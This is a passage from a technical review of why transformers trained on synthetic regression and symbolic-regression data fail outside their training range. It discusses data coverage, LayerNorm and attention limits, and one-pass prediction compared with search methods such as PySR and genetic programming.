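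A small experiment by Naim and colleagues shows that even a simple combination can be hard for a transformer. They trained one model on constants and on lines through the origin, as separate problems. Any straight line is the sum of one of each. For example, 0.3 + 0.5x is the constant 0.3 plus the line 0.5x. On ordinary lines with coefficients between -1 and 1, this model's error was 0.11, about a quarter of the mean square of the outputs, compared with 0.000009 for the standard model. A third model, trained on several fixed proportions of constant to slope, had an error of 0.01.

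Training on more combinations gave better results on new ones, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the model trained on the separate parts did not learn to add them, although each part was well within its training range. For functions with many parts, training might therefore need to include a large share of the combinations.

### Which points and which formulas

In symbolic regression, the training data can also be too uniform in how the points are arranged. Voigt and colleagues examined this with three versions of their own 86-million-parameter transformer. The standard version trained on varied point patterns, some of them concentrated in part of the domain. The second trained only on points spread evenly over the whole domain. The third kept the varied patterns but used randomly generated formulas instead of the standard ones, which came from a systematic list of short formulas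 without duplicates.

The table shows recovery rates on SRBench for evenly distributed test points.

| Training formulas | Training points | Whole domain | Smaller box inside it | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic list | Varied patterns | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Systematic list | Evenly spread | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Random | Varied patterns | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first two models are equally good when the points cover the whole domain. When the points come from a smaller box, the model trained on evenly spread points recovers essentially nothing, while the other loses no accuracy. All the numbers are within the training interval, and only their arrangement differs from the training data. The points are bunched together, much like the inputs in the widening experiment of Naim and colleagues. The first model's failure on them suggests that an interval alone is a poor description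 of what a training set covers.

The published models follow the same pattern. NeSymReS was trained on points drawn from a random smaller box for each problem, while SymFormer was trained on points spread over the full domain. When the input points are confined to a smaller box, recovery drops much less for NeSymReS than for SymFormer.

Varied point patterns help much less outside the domain, where they raise recovery only from 0.01 to 0.09. The search program PySR recovers 0.40 of the formulas from outside points. Variety inside a region does not seem to help the model much outside it.

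The choice of formulas has an even larger effect. Training on random formulas instead of the systematic list reduces recovery from 0.35 to 0.03 and lengthens the model's answers from about 6 operators to 11 on average. The systematic list probably does better partly because it resembles the test, since SRBench consists mostly of short physics formulas. That is still a coverage effect, but it shows how well a training set suits one benchmark rather than how general the model is. The model trained on random formulas does no worse outside the domain than inside, presumably because its accuracy inside is already so low.

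### A better training recipe

Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) make the most ambitious version of the coverage argument in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*. They argue that the pre-training approach is sound, and that pre-trained models have trailed search methods because of how researchers train them. Their system, RASR, changes both the synthetic data and the training objective.

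Earlier generators usually drew each input independently from a simple distribution. RASR takes its inputs from the generator behind TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. That generator builds a random network of causes and effects and uses some of the network's variables as the columns of a table, so the columns can be correlated or redundant, as they often are in real data. RASR also adds irrelevant columns that the model must learn to ignore, and it adds noise to 60% of the datasets.

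RASR's generator also chooses the constants in each formula to suit the data. A constant drawn from a fixed range can easily make a formula useless, for example by pushing an exponential to enormous values. The generator works outward from the innermost part of the formula, computes that part on the actual inputs, and picks constants that keep the next operation in a reasonable range.

After pre-training on about 62 million of these datasets, the model undergoes reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. The model generates 128 formulas for each dataset. A least-squares routine fits each formula's constants on part of the data, and the formula's score is its accuracy on the rest minus a penalty for its size. Pre-training rewarded the model for reproducing one particular formula piece by piece, even though many formulas can describe the same function. The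 new score can be computed without a true formula, so this stage can include data that no simple formula generated.

#### Results against genetic programming

Otte and colleagues tested RASR mainly on 12 regression datasets from the updated SRBench, most of them real-world. The main competitors were search methods based on genetic programming, such as Operon. RASR had the best average rank among 28 methods, while the next-best pre-trained models ranked 18th and 19th. The lowest error on each dataset was on average 7.4% below RASR's.

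They also used two sets of problems with known formulas, and counted a problem as solved if R² on the test points exceeded 0.999, a looser standard than recovering the formula. On the Strogatz problems, which come from differential equations, RASR solved 99.3% and Operon 86.4%. On the Feynman physics problems, RASR solved 78.9%, Operon 85.2%, and the pre-trained model Flash-ANSR 89.5%.

Otte and colleagues note that Flash-ANSR's training inputs closely resemble the inputs in the Feynman problems, which are independent and evenly distributed. Flash-ANSR's advantage disappears on Strogatz. The ranking of pre-trained models therefore depends partly on which model's training data most resemble the test data, as the coverage explanation predicts.

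The results are strong evidence that pre-trained models can perform much better than earlier ones did. However, they come from only 12 main datasets. On one of these, PySR failed in all 30 runs and Operon failed in 26, and the ranking gives each failed run an R² of 0.

#### What the new data contributed

To isolate the effect of the data, Otte and colleagues trained a smaller model on an older style of synthetic data. The table shows the average gap to the best error on each dataset, so lower is better.

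| Training data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Older style | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| RASR's | 9.4% | 9.5% |

The new data improve accuracy substantially, and reinforcement learning adds no further improvement at this model size. In the full-size model, reinforcement learning reduces the gap from 10.0% to 7.4% and shortens the formulas by about a quarter. However, the older-style data also lack standardisation, which RASR applies throughout, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from greater variety.

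For each new dataset, RASR also generates 1,024 candidate formulas and tunes the constants of each valid, distinct one. Without that tuning, the smaller model's gap rises from 9.5% to 28.3%, a larger increase than switching to the older-style data causes. The results therefore only partly support the claim that training was the main problem, because the best ones also depend on fitting each new dataset.

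These results also do not show that RASR works outside its training range. The evaluation splits each dataset at random, using 75% of the rows for fitting and 25% for testing, so the two groups cover roughly the same values. Otte and colleagues report no test with queries outside the range of the data, or with context from an unfamiliar part of a function.

RASR's training data had at most 1,024 rows and 11 features. Four of the 12 datasets were too large for it even with a cap of 2,048 rows, so Otte and colleagues removed rows or features to make them fit. On the other eight, the gap between RASR's error and the best error was about 4% instead of 7.4%. This suggests that the limits of the training data still matter, although the four large datasets may differ in other ways.

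### Whether more data helps outside the interval

Voigt and colleagues take the opposite position to Otte and colleagues. They write that "data scaling is not the answer" and that larger or more diverse training sets are unlikely to solve the generalisation problem, but their own scaling experiments do not establish this.

Those experiments increased the number of distinct training formulas from 1 million to 16 million and measured recovery on 119 Feynman formulas. The recovery rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and the last doubling still added 0.05. Increasing the number of decoder layers, the part of the network that writes the formula, from 1 to 16 raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.49. All of these tests used points from inside the pre-training domain. They show that more formulas and larger models improve recovery there, but they did not measure recovery outside it.

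About 51% of the Feynman formulas were also in the training data, and these made up 82.6% of the formulas the model recovered. The model was about 4.5 times as likely to recover a formula from its training data as one that wasn't there. Voigt and colleagues attribute most of the recoveries to memorisation. But their training formulas come from a list of short ones, so the formulas missing from it are probably also harder. On synthetic formulas, where the two groups are more alike, the largest model recovered 15% of those in its training data and 13% of those held out. This small difference suggests memorisation matters much less than the Feynman figures imply.

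The ablation on point patterns and formulas supports their position better, because it did include tests outside the training domain. No change in variety raised recovery outside the domain above 0.09. But those models all had the same training domain, so the experiment shows only that a more varied sample of one region does little for another. It does not test the "easy fix" of enlarging the region. Voigt and colleagues themselves write in their supplement that a pre-trained model can be fairly general if its domain is large enough.

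Naim and colleagues directly tested the effect of enlarging the training region, and the boundary where failure begins moved. Coverage therefore explains much of where the models start to fail. It explains less well why they still deteriorate so quickly beyond each new boundary, even though the examples in the prompt are enough to determine the line exactly.

Widening the training interval is also unlikely to be easy for problems with many variables. Doubling the interval for each of ten variables makes the region to cover 1,024 times larger. With a fixed training budget, the model then gets far fewer examples from each part of the region. The straight-line results show that accuracy near the centre can suffer even with one variable.

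## Second explanation: limits built into the transformer

Wider training intervals only moved the point at which the straight-line models of Naim and colleagues began to fail. A second explanation is that standard components of the transformer prevent a model from extrapolating, whatever data it learned from.

The two main possible causes within the transformer are a normalisation step just before the output, which limits how large a prediction can be, and attention, which can end up using only a few of the examples in the prompt. If either were the whole cause, replacing it would let the model predict correctly outside its training interval.

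### Why simpler networks continue as straight lines

Long before researchers tested transformers on regression, they noticed that a network's design affects how it extrapolates. The simplest case is a feedforward network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network with a single input can only produce a graph made of connected straight segments, so its slope stays constant beyond the last bend.

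Along any direction, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line, but the last bend could in principle be far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that in practice the network straightens out almost immediately. The paper proved that in a very wide two-layer ReLU network, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

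In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on y = x² between -3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x - 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

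The same reasoning predicts when a ReLU network will extrapolate well. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on both extrapolates it with almost no error. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear functions of several variables, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When some input variables were always positive in training, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. Whether a network correctly extrapolates a function that its design allows it to extrapolate therefore depends on the training data.

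Transformers contain feedforward layers, but these results do not transfer directly to in-context regression. A transformer's input is the whole prompt, and the right answer is not a linear function of the prompt even when the task is a straight line. From two examples, the prediction at x is y1 + (y2 - y1)(x - x1)/(x2 - x1), which requires multiplying and dividing numbers in the prompt. A network that extrapolates linearly will get this wrong far from its training data. But when only the outputs in the prompt grow, as happens with larger coefficients, the answer is linear in them, so doubling y1 and y2 doubles the prediction. ReLU extrapolation therefore explains failures on shifted x values more naturally than failures on larger coefficients.

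### The limit on the size of a prediction

In the models of Naim and colleagues, an encoder multiplies each number in the prompt by a learned vector of 256 numbers. Each layer then adds another vector to the result. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Each layer works from a normalised copy of the residual stream, so it can add only a limited amount, however large the stream becomes. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses this fact to bound the vectors inside a language model, where the starting vectors are also limited because they come from a fixed vocabulary. In regression, the starting vector for an input x is x times a learned vector, so the residual stream can still grow with x despite the normalisation inside the layers.

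The limit comes from one more normalisation after the last layer. The usual kind, LayerNorm, takes a vector z with d entries, subtracts their mean m, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

LN(z) = γ · (z - m)/√(s² + ε) + β

Here s² is the variance of the entries, and ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The bound follows in four steps:

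1. Before the scale and shift, the squared length of the vector is the sum of the (z - m)² terms divided by s² + ε. That sum is d·s² by the definition of variance, so the squared length is at most d and the length is at most √d.
2. Multiplying by γ stretches the vector by at most the largest absolute value in γ.
3. Adding β increases the length by at most the length of β. The final length is therefore at most max|γ|·√d + ‖β‖.
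4. The decoder, which turns this vector into a prediction, is a continuous function. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set of vectors has a largest and a smallest value, so no prompt can push the prediction beyond some fixed number B.

Any non-constant polynomial exceeds B somewhere, so a model of this design cannot answer every query correctly, even with unlimited training data. Naim and colleagues prove the same result for RMSNorm, a common alternative to LayerNorm.

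With d = 256, γ = 1 and β = 0, the final vector has a length of at most 16. A linear decoder multiplies this vector by a learned weight vector w, so the prediction can't exceed 16 times the length of w, leaving aside any constant the decoder adds. The straight lines in training had inputs and coefficients between -1 and 1, so their outputs never exceeded 2, and a weight vector of length 1/8 is enough to produce them. In the hardest test, where the coefficients range up to σ = 10, the outputs can reach 20. Producing them would require a weight vector at least ten times as long, and nothing in the training data would lead the model to learn one.

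The proof shows only that a limit exists. Its position depends on γ, β and the decoder, all of which the model learns. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for very wide feedforward networks. A single LayerNorm anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. The paper also shows that the guarantee holds for the weights that training finds, but not for every set of weights that fits the training data.

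Ziomek and colleagues see the ceiling as an advantage. For instance, a robot's controller should not respond with an extreme voltage to a camera image brighter than any in training. Limits also make networks easier to train. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, replaced the normalisation layers of an image-recognition transformer with simple functions. Functions with a limited output worked best, and with a linear function the network failed to train until the researchers clipped the function's output.

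Normalisation limits the final output, but it can help with regression earlier in the network. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that uses LayerNorm to do the division in the least-squares formula.

### Where the predictions settle

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher observed this ceiling in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), two years before the proof. They trained models on inputs and coefficients between -5 and 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of y = 9x, their largest model followed the line up to about 30 and then kept predicting roughly 30 as x increased. At still larger x, the predictions became erratic but stayed between -30 and 30. They call these limits boundary values.

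Model size had a small effect. Among models trained on normally distributed numbers, the outputs of a 12-layer model levelled off at about 13.7 on y = 10x, compared with about 12 for a six-layer model. The 2024 study conjectures that the models memorise the largest and smallest outputs in training. A simpler possibility is that training never rewards the model for being able to produce larger outputs. Either way, the boundary values depend on the training data, which fits the finding that wider training intervals move the point of failure.

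When the examples stay in the training interval and only the query moves far away, the predictions can instead settle well inside the range of training outputs. In one version of the straight-line model, with a nonlinear encoder and decoder, Naim and colleagues found that predictions settled at -0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. In their ten-input task, with 40 examples held fixed, the final value depended on which axis the query moved along and in which direction.

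This happens because of the residual stream. With a linear encoder, the query's starting vector is x times a fixed vector, and the layers can add only a limited amount to it. At x = 1,000, the starting vector dominates the total, and its direction doesn't depend on the examples. The final normalisation then removes the length, so the decoder receives nearly the same vector for every large positive x. The prediction settles at one value for large positive x and usually another for large negative x, whatever function the examples come from. Naim and colleagues prove a similar result for a single attention layer without normalisation, where the fastest-growing part of the output depends on the learned weights and the number of examples but not on the examples' values.

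Fixed predictions also occur in quite different models. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and found that predictions usually drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that is the average training output, which is zero for the straight lines here. Values such as -0.39 and 0.15 are fairly close to zero, but 30 is not. The mechanism also seems to differ. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller internal vectors, so the network's constant terms dominated, whereas a distant query produces a larger internal vector in the regression models.

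### How attention can ignore most of the examples

The second possible cause is attention, the step that brings information from the examples to the query. The main models have eight attention heads per layer, and each head gives every position in the prompt a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which produces weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the information at those positions.

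Suppose that the highest of n scores leads all the others by at least Δ. Each of the other n - 1 positions then has at most e^(-Δ) times the weight of the top one, so the top position's weight is at least

1/(1 + (n - 1)e^(-Δ))

A prompt with 40 examples and a query has 81 positions, because each example's input and output occupy separate positions. If the top position's score leads every other by 4.4, that position is guaranteed about half of the weight, and a lead of 10 guarantees it 99.6%. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves a converse, which for 81 positions means that one position can take half of the weight only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 4.4.

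Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, found a clear case of this in models that had to determine whether every number in a sequence was positive. When a sequence contained the number 70, far larger than those in training, the attention layer gave it almost all of the weight, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive. The model could still classify the individual numbers correctly, so the necessary information was available.

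A large number also disrupted regression. The 2025 study gave a model points from the line y = x, starting with x = 100. The model then predicted 2.15 at x = 0.78 and 0.96 at x = 0.26. These errors cannot come from a limit on the output, because the right answers are small.

According to the study, such concentration is inevitable because large numbers produce large vectors and therefore large differences in score. This argument applies less well to GPT-style models, which normalise each vector before computing the scores. A large number can still change the vector's direction, but the scores can't keep growing as the number does. In the study, a score lead of about 4 also counts as enough to make the other weights negligible. That is roughly true for a handful of positions, but with 81 positions it guarantees the top one only about 40% of the weight.

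#### Effective context size

Naim and colleagues measure concentration with the effective context size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 81 positions, it is 81 if all the weights are equal, about 4 if one position has half of the weight and the other 80 share the rest equally, and 1 if one position has all the weight.

In tests of the straight-line model, the examples stayed in the training interval and the query was drawn from between -σ and σ. The average effective context size in the first layer fell as σ increased, reaching about 1.8 at σ = 9. A head has roughly this value when one position takes three-quarters of the attention weight and the other positions share the rest.

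This shows that attention concentrates as the query moves away, but not that concentration causes the errors. The main tests keep the query in its usual range and enlarge the coefficients instead, and Naim and colleagues report no measurements of concentration for larger coefficients. A small effective context can also be enough to fit a straight line, which needs only two examples. With eight heads in each of 12 layers, different heads could still attend to different parts of the prompt.

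### What happens when the suspected parts are removed

A better test is to change the suspected component and retrain the model. Naim and colleagues did this for straight lines. The table gives the mean squared error in their main test, where the coefficients range from -σ to σ.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
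| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Final γ fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 5.76 | 38.68 |
| Attention only, two layers | below 0.005 | 0.03 | 6.26 | 39.17 |
| Smoothed softmax | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 4.57 | 32.93 |
| Entmax | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 4.29 | 28.06 |
| No attention or normalisation | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
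| *Exact answers, cut off at ±2* | 0 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 26.0 |
| *Always predicting zero* | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The last two rows show the expected errors of two simple rules, calculated from the distribution of the test lines, rather than the errors of trained models. The first rule computes every line exactly but caps the result at 2, the largest output possible in training.

Removing the final normalisation raised the error at σ = 10 from 27.06 to 35.98. Training with a larger γ, which allows a longer final vector, gave a similar result. Naim and colleagues also changed γ in an already trained model. Multiplying it by 5 reduced the error at σ = 10 to 16.3, but raised the error at σ = 1 to 11.2, which is about 25 times worse than always predicting zero. Removing the normalisation from a trained model raised the error at σ = 1 to 434. Neither change to a trained model reveals much about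 its internal rule, because the decoder had learned to work with vectors of a particular size.

Changes to attention were no more successful. Smoothed attention divides the scores by a constant to spread the weights more evenly. Sparsemax and entmax replace softmax with functions that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Linear attention drops the exponential, which removes the mechanism behind the bound on the top weight, but the model still fails. When Naim and colleagues smoothed a trained model's attention, its errors rose both inside and outside the training range.

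In a 2025 study, Naim and colleagues proposed replacing softmax with scaled signed averaging, a function that grows polynomially instead of exponentially. In its simplest setting, a position with a score of 4.4 gets 5.4 times the weight of a position with a score of 0, compared with about 81 times under softmax. They report that the replacement substantially improves generalisation on both of their tasks. This is the best evidence that the choice of attention function matters, but linear attention's failure suggests that avoiding softmax is not enough.

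The most informative row in the table may be the one for the model with no attention or normalisation. This model passes each example through a feedforward network, averages the results, and passes the average and the query through another network. Its error at σ = 10 is larger than that of any transformer in the table, and neither attention nor normalisation can be the cause. The failure is therefore not specific to transformers. The result doesn't prove that attention and normalisation are harmless, because this design has weaknesses of its own.

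Outside the training range, none of the trained models does much better than the rule that cuts off exact answers at ±2, and the standard transformer's errors are close to the rule's at every σ in the table. Models with quite different components all have trouble producing outputs beyond those they learned to produce. This suggests the cause is the training data or some limitation that all of these networks share.

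### Is the model clipping a correct answer?

The match with the cut-off rule suggests that the transformer may work out the right line internally, and that only the final normalisation prevents it from returning a large number. Naim and colleagues tested this by multiplying every output in the prompt by a factor α and leaving the inputs unchanged. If the examples came from y = 0.5x and α is 10, the new examples fit y = 5x, so the right prediction also becomes ten times larger.

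They then measured the average size of the new predictions and divided it by α times the average size of the original ones. Least squares has a ratio of 1 at every α. If the outputs become ten times larger (α = 10) and the predictions only double, the ratio is 0.2. The standard transformer's errors grew as α increased, but so would those of a model that clipped correct answers. If clipping were the only problem, the ratio for the model trained without final normalisation would stay near 1, but it also fell well below 1.

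This makes clipping alone an unlikely explanation, although the evidence is indirect because the retrained model may have learned a different rule from the standard one. Clipping also cannot explain why a model predicts 2.15 when the right answer is 0.78, or why its predictions settle at -0.39 for distant queries on lines whose values keep growing.

Removing the final normalisation removes the limit on the prediction's size only when the query itself can grow. The example outputs have their own positions in the prompt, and they can affect the query's vector only through what the layers add to it. Each layer still receives normalised vectors, so those additions have a maximum size. In this test, the query stays between -1 and 1, so its starting vector is also small. The prediction therefore can't exceed some fixed value however large the example outputs become, and the ratio must eventually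 fall towards zero.

The mathematical case for a built-in limit is therefore stronger than the experiment without final normalisation suggests. Both this argument and the original proof rule out accuracy over an unlimited range, but neither shows where the failure begins. A model could in principle have a ceiling of 1,000 and handle every line in these tests correctly, so the proofs don't explain why a model trained on outputs up to 2 is already inaccurate at outputs of 4.

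### Whether the limits apply to larger models

Most of these experiments use small transformers, and larger ones do somewhat better. In the 2024 study, Naim and colleagues compared models trained on normally distributed inputs and coefficients with a standard deviation of 1. When the test coefficients had a standard deviation of 10, the error was 153 for a model with one layer and one head, 74 for a model with 12 layers and 65 for a model with 18. Always predicting zero gave an error of 199, while averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave an error of about 4, so even the largest transformer was far from using the prompt well.

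The 2025 study by Naim and colleagues also tested two of Meta's language models from 2024 on judging whether the numbers in a sequence are positive. Given a few worked examples, LLaMA 3.1 8B failed on numbers from a wider range, but the larger LLaMA 3.3 70B did better. The 8B model could also handle large numbers after further training on the task. Both models still had trouble with longer sequences. These results suggest that performance on large numbers improves with size and training, although the study concludes that the failure "is not a matter of scale". The results are also limited evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

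The proof of a maximum output does not apply directly to language models. A regression transformer converts its final vector into a single number, so a limit on the vector also limits the answer. A language model uses its final vector to choose the next piece of text. It can write 3,600 as a series of digits, none of which requires a large internal value, so the size of the vector does not limit the size of the number it can write. The model may still get the arithmetic wrong.

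Symbolic regression transformers such as NeSymReS and SymFormer return formulas, which can produce values far beyond any limit on the models' internal vectors. A limit on numerical outputs therefore cannot explain why these models fail to recover formulas from points outside the training domain.

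## Third explanation: one-pass prediction does not fit each new problem

A third explanation is that the transformers, whether they write formulas or return numbers, produce an answer in a single pass without testing it against the data points of the new problem. A search-based method tests every candidate it considers against those points.

The distinction comes from Bayesian statistics, where researchers call the one-pass approach amortised inference. If the explanation is right, methods that fit each new problem should stay accurate outside the training interval, and adding such fitting to a one-pass model should restore at least some of the lost accuracy.

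### What each method minimises

Suppose a new problem consists of a dataset D with the points (x1, y1), ..., (xn, yn). A search looks for

f̂ = argmin over f in F of Σ L(yi, f(xi))

where F is the formula family and L is a loss such as squared error. The sum covers the points of this problem and no others.

An amortised predictor is a network g with weights φ. Training looks for

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(y, g_φ(D)(x)) over problems drawn from P

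where P is the distribution of training problems, x is a query and y is its correct answer. After training, the weights stay fixed. The answer to a new problem is simply g_φ*(D), and the procedure never computes the loss on D. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, use a similar pair of equations to relate ordinary training, in-context learning and several methods in between.

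A low average loss limits how often a model can make large errors on problems drawn from P. The straight-line transformer of Naim and colleagues had an average squared error of 0.000009 under its training conditions. Because squared errors are never negative, at most 0.9% of its predictions under those conditions can have a squared error above 0.001. This limit does not apply to a dataset with inputs between 50 and 60 if P never produces one.

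A search is guaranteed to return a formula that fits the given dataset at least as well as any other candidate it tried. That formula may still be wrong, and it will fit poorly if all the candidates do.

### One problem, two procedures

Take points from y = x² with x between 50 and 60, and a transformer trained on inputs from -10 to 10. The transformer that Voigt and colleagues built for their own experiments would handle the points in three steps:

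1. An encoder turns the points into vectors.
2. A decoder writes a formula piece by piece, with a placeholder for any constant. Suppose that it wrongly writes c·x.
3. BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, adjusts c to fit the points. The result is about 55.3x.

Only the third step computes an error on these points. The formula 55.3x typically misses them by about 160, and because the data are exact, this error shows that something is wrong. But the optimiser can only change c, and the procedure cannot go back to the second step, where the mistake happened. It therefore returns 55.3x, which gives 166 at x = 3 instead of 9.

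Genetic programming, the approach behind PySR and Operon, goes through a loop instead. Implementations differ in the details, but a run on the same points could look like this:

1. The program generates a population of small random expression trees, such as x + 2, cos(x) and 3·x.
2. It scores each tree on the points. At x = 55, the tree 3·x gives 165 instead of 3,025, and its typical error is about 2,900.
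3. It refits the constants. This turns 3·x into 55.3·x and reduces the typical error to about 160.
4. It keeps the better trees and makes new ones from them, either by changing a part at random or by swapping parts between two trees. The tree 55.3·x is a multiplication with two inputs, and replacing the constant with x gives x·x.
5. It scores the new trees and repeats the process. The error of x·x is zero, so it displaces the others.

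Genetic programming also produces 55.3x, the transformer's final answer, but only as a candidate with a poor score. Scoring needs no training interval because it just means evaluating a formula and subtracting the result from the data, which works as well for 3,025 as for 25.

The scoring step can reject wrong formulas but doesn't generate new ones, so if no change ever produced x·x, the search would end with the best of its wrong candidates. This happens often. Even under the best conditions, PySR recovers fewer than half of the SRBench formulas.

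#### Partial fitting in published transformers

A transformer can also write several candidate formulas using beam search, which keeps the most promising partial formulas at each step instead of only one. When Voigt and colleagues increased the number kept from one to two, recovery on the Feynman formulas rose from 0.21 to 0.45, and the average formula shrank from about 18 operators to 12. Keeping 16 raised recovery only to 0.51. They tested this only inside the training domain, where a correct formula is likely to be among the first few candidates. Outside it, keeping more candidates may just add more wrong formulas.

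NeSymReS and E2E both fit constants to each new dataset, but only E2E maintains its R² near the data when the dataset comes from outside the training domain. One likely reason is that E2E's formulas contain about 20 operators and a dozen or more constants, compared with four to six operators for NeSymReS, so the optimiser has much more to adjust. E2E also standardises its inputs, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, fitting constants does not restore recovery of the correct formula, because the model still predicts the formula's structure in a single pass.

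A better comparison is DSR, which trains a neural network from scratch on each problem by reinforcement learning, using the fit to the data as the reward. Its recovery rate is 0.28 inside the kind of domain NeSymReS was trained on and 0.26 outside it. A neural network can therefore write formulas about equally well in both regions if it is trained on the problem itself. Voigt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pre-trained models on each new problem might help for the same reason.

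### Whether a single pass can contain an optimiser

The main objection to this explanation is that a single pass through a network can involve a lot of computation, possibly including an optimisation. Several studies have found that transformers trained on in-context regression can behave like gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate by repeatedly moving it in the direction that reduces the error. Mittal and colleagues cite this work but think it is unclear how far the findings extend beyond specific set-ups. If a transformer had fully learned least squares, it would be right on every line without changing its weights or checking its answer.

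So making only one pass cannot be a sufficient cause of failure. But a network might learn an optimiser that works only in the training range, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the task is to find the slope w* of a line through the origin, and each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the current estimate w. If η is the step size and m is the mean of x² over the examples, one step changes the error as follows:

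new error = (1 - ηm) · old error

For inputs spread evenly between -1 and 1, m is 1/3. A step size of 3 makes the factor zero, so the network finds the exact slope in one step, and training would favour this value. If the inputs become three times as large, m rises to 3 and the factor becomes -8, so each step makes the error eight times larger. An ordinary optimiser can compute the loss after each step and take a shorter step if the loss has risen, but a network with a fixed step size cannot.

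In this example, the factor depends on the inputs but not on w*, so larger inputs ruin the estimate, while larger coefficients do not increase its relative error. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' results on linear functions. The example cannot explain why Naim and colleagues' models fail on larger coefficients, so those models must work differently, at least in part.

The objection narrows the explanation to the claim that one-pass models lack a correction that still works on unfamiliar data. A network could in principle learn such a correction, and the explanation does not account for why training fails to produce one.

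### The cost of searching

Amortised prediction exists because searching is slow, as the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their size. Voigt and colleagues measured the average time per formula on the Feynman problems. UDFS is Kahlmeyer and colleagues' exhaustive search method, and gplearn is another genetic programming tool.

| Method | Type | Seconds per formula |
|---|---|---|
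| UDFS | Search | 61.10 |
| DSR | Network trained on each problem | 20.05 |
| gplearn | Search | 9.10 |
| Operon | Search | 7.28 |
| PySR | Search | 3.82 |
| 16-layer transformer, on a CPU | One pass | 1.58 |
| 16-layer transformer, on a GPU | One pass | 0.32 |
| 1-layer transformer, on a CPU | One pass | 0.32 |
| 1-layer transformer, on a GPU | One pass | 0.06 |

Voigt and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.3 to 3 orders of magnitude, or roughly 200 to 1,000 times. Those figures apply only when UDFS, the slowest search, is compared with the one-layer transformer, which recovers fewer formulas than the 16-layer one. PySR is a more relevant competitor because it recovers the most formulas on SRBench. The 16-layer transformer is about 12 times as fast as PySR on a GPU and 2.4 times as fast on a CPU.

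These times also exclude pre-training. The 16-layer model saves 3.5 seconds per formula over PySR, so if its pre-training took one day, it would need to process about 25,000 datasets to recover that time. That could be worthwhile for a laboratory that analyses measurements automatically. A scientist with one dataset saves only a few seconds and takes on the risk that the data lie outside the training domain.

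### The same contrast in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have compared the two approaches on a different problem, where the right answer is a probability distribution. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior distribution describes how plausible different values of a model's unknown parameters are before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible the parameter values are after seeing the data.

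The standard way to compute a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes new parameter values and uses the prior times the likelihood of the observed data to decide whether to accept them. Neural posterior estimation instead trains a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data. The trained network then returns a posterior for any new dataset in one pass. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for such networks, notes that MCMC returns the posterior of the assumed model by construction if it converges. A network's output can deviate from that posterior when the real data differ from the simulations.

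#### A network that becomes too certain

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift on a problem with a known solution. Each of ten unknown means has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and is observed once, with noise. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the correct posterior for each mean is centred on half the observed value, with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

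In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), a network trained on 1,024 simulated datasets was given new observations further and further from 0. When the observations were close to 2, the network returned posteriors with almost no spread, even though the correct posterior was quite wide. The paper describes this kind of overconfidence as common when such networks extrapolate.

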